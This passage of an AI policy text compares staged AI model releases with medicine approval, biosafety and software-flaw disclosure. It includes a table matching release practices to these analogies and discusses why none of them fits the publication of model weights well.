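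Medicine approval is a useful comparison for other features of AI releases. A drug company tests a new medicine on increasingly large groups of people and shows the results to a regulator, which weighs the benefits against the side effects before allowing sales. Doctors control access to many medicines, and the regulator can act if new dangers appear after approval.

Independent boards also review medical studies before they begin. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe how these boards exempt the safest studies, review slightly riskier ones quickly and examine the rest in full. The boards can stop a study even after approving it. AI regulators could use a similar system to avoid delaying harmless models.

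For questions of public access, medicine is a better comparison than biosafety because its rules assume that a useful product should eventually reach people. When a live vaccine leaves the laboratory, for example, it needs approval from medicines regulators, and a high biosafety level does not replace that approval.

| Feature of an AI release | Closest comparison | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated tests and protected weights | Biosafety and biosecurity | The aim is to keep something dangerous inside |
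| A head start for defenders | Disclosure of software flaws | They need time to make repairs |
| Testing with gradually larger groups | Approval of medicines | Each stage can reveal problems before more people are affected |
| Extra access for vetted specialists | Prescription medicines | Some people have a good reason to use a risky product |
| Monitoring and withdrawal of a hosted model | Safety checks after a medicine's approval | Some dangers appear only in wider use |

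The comparison with medicine has weaknesses too. A trial can test a drug for a particular disease, but a general-purpose model has too many uses to test them all. A drug's side effects mostly harm the person who takes it, while a criminal uses a model to harm someone else. A drug company cannot approve its own medicine, but an AI company usually decides for itself whether to release its model.

None of these comparisons fits publishing model weights well. A patient cannot turn one pill into unlimited free copies, and publishing a software flaw does not give every reader a tool for finding more. The bird flu papers are closer, because nobody could have withdrawn the information after publication. But a reader would have needed a laboratory, live virus and considerable skill to use that information, while someone who downloads a model needs only suitable hardware.
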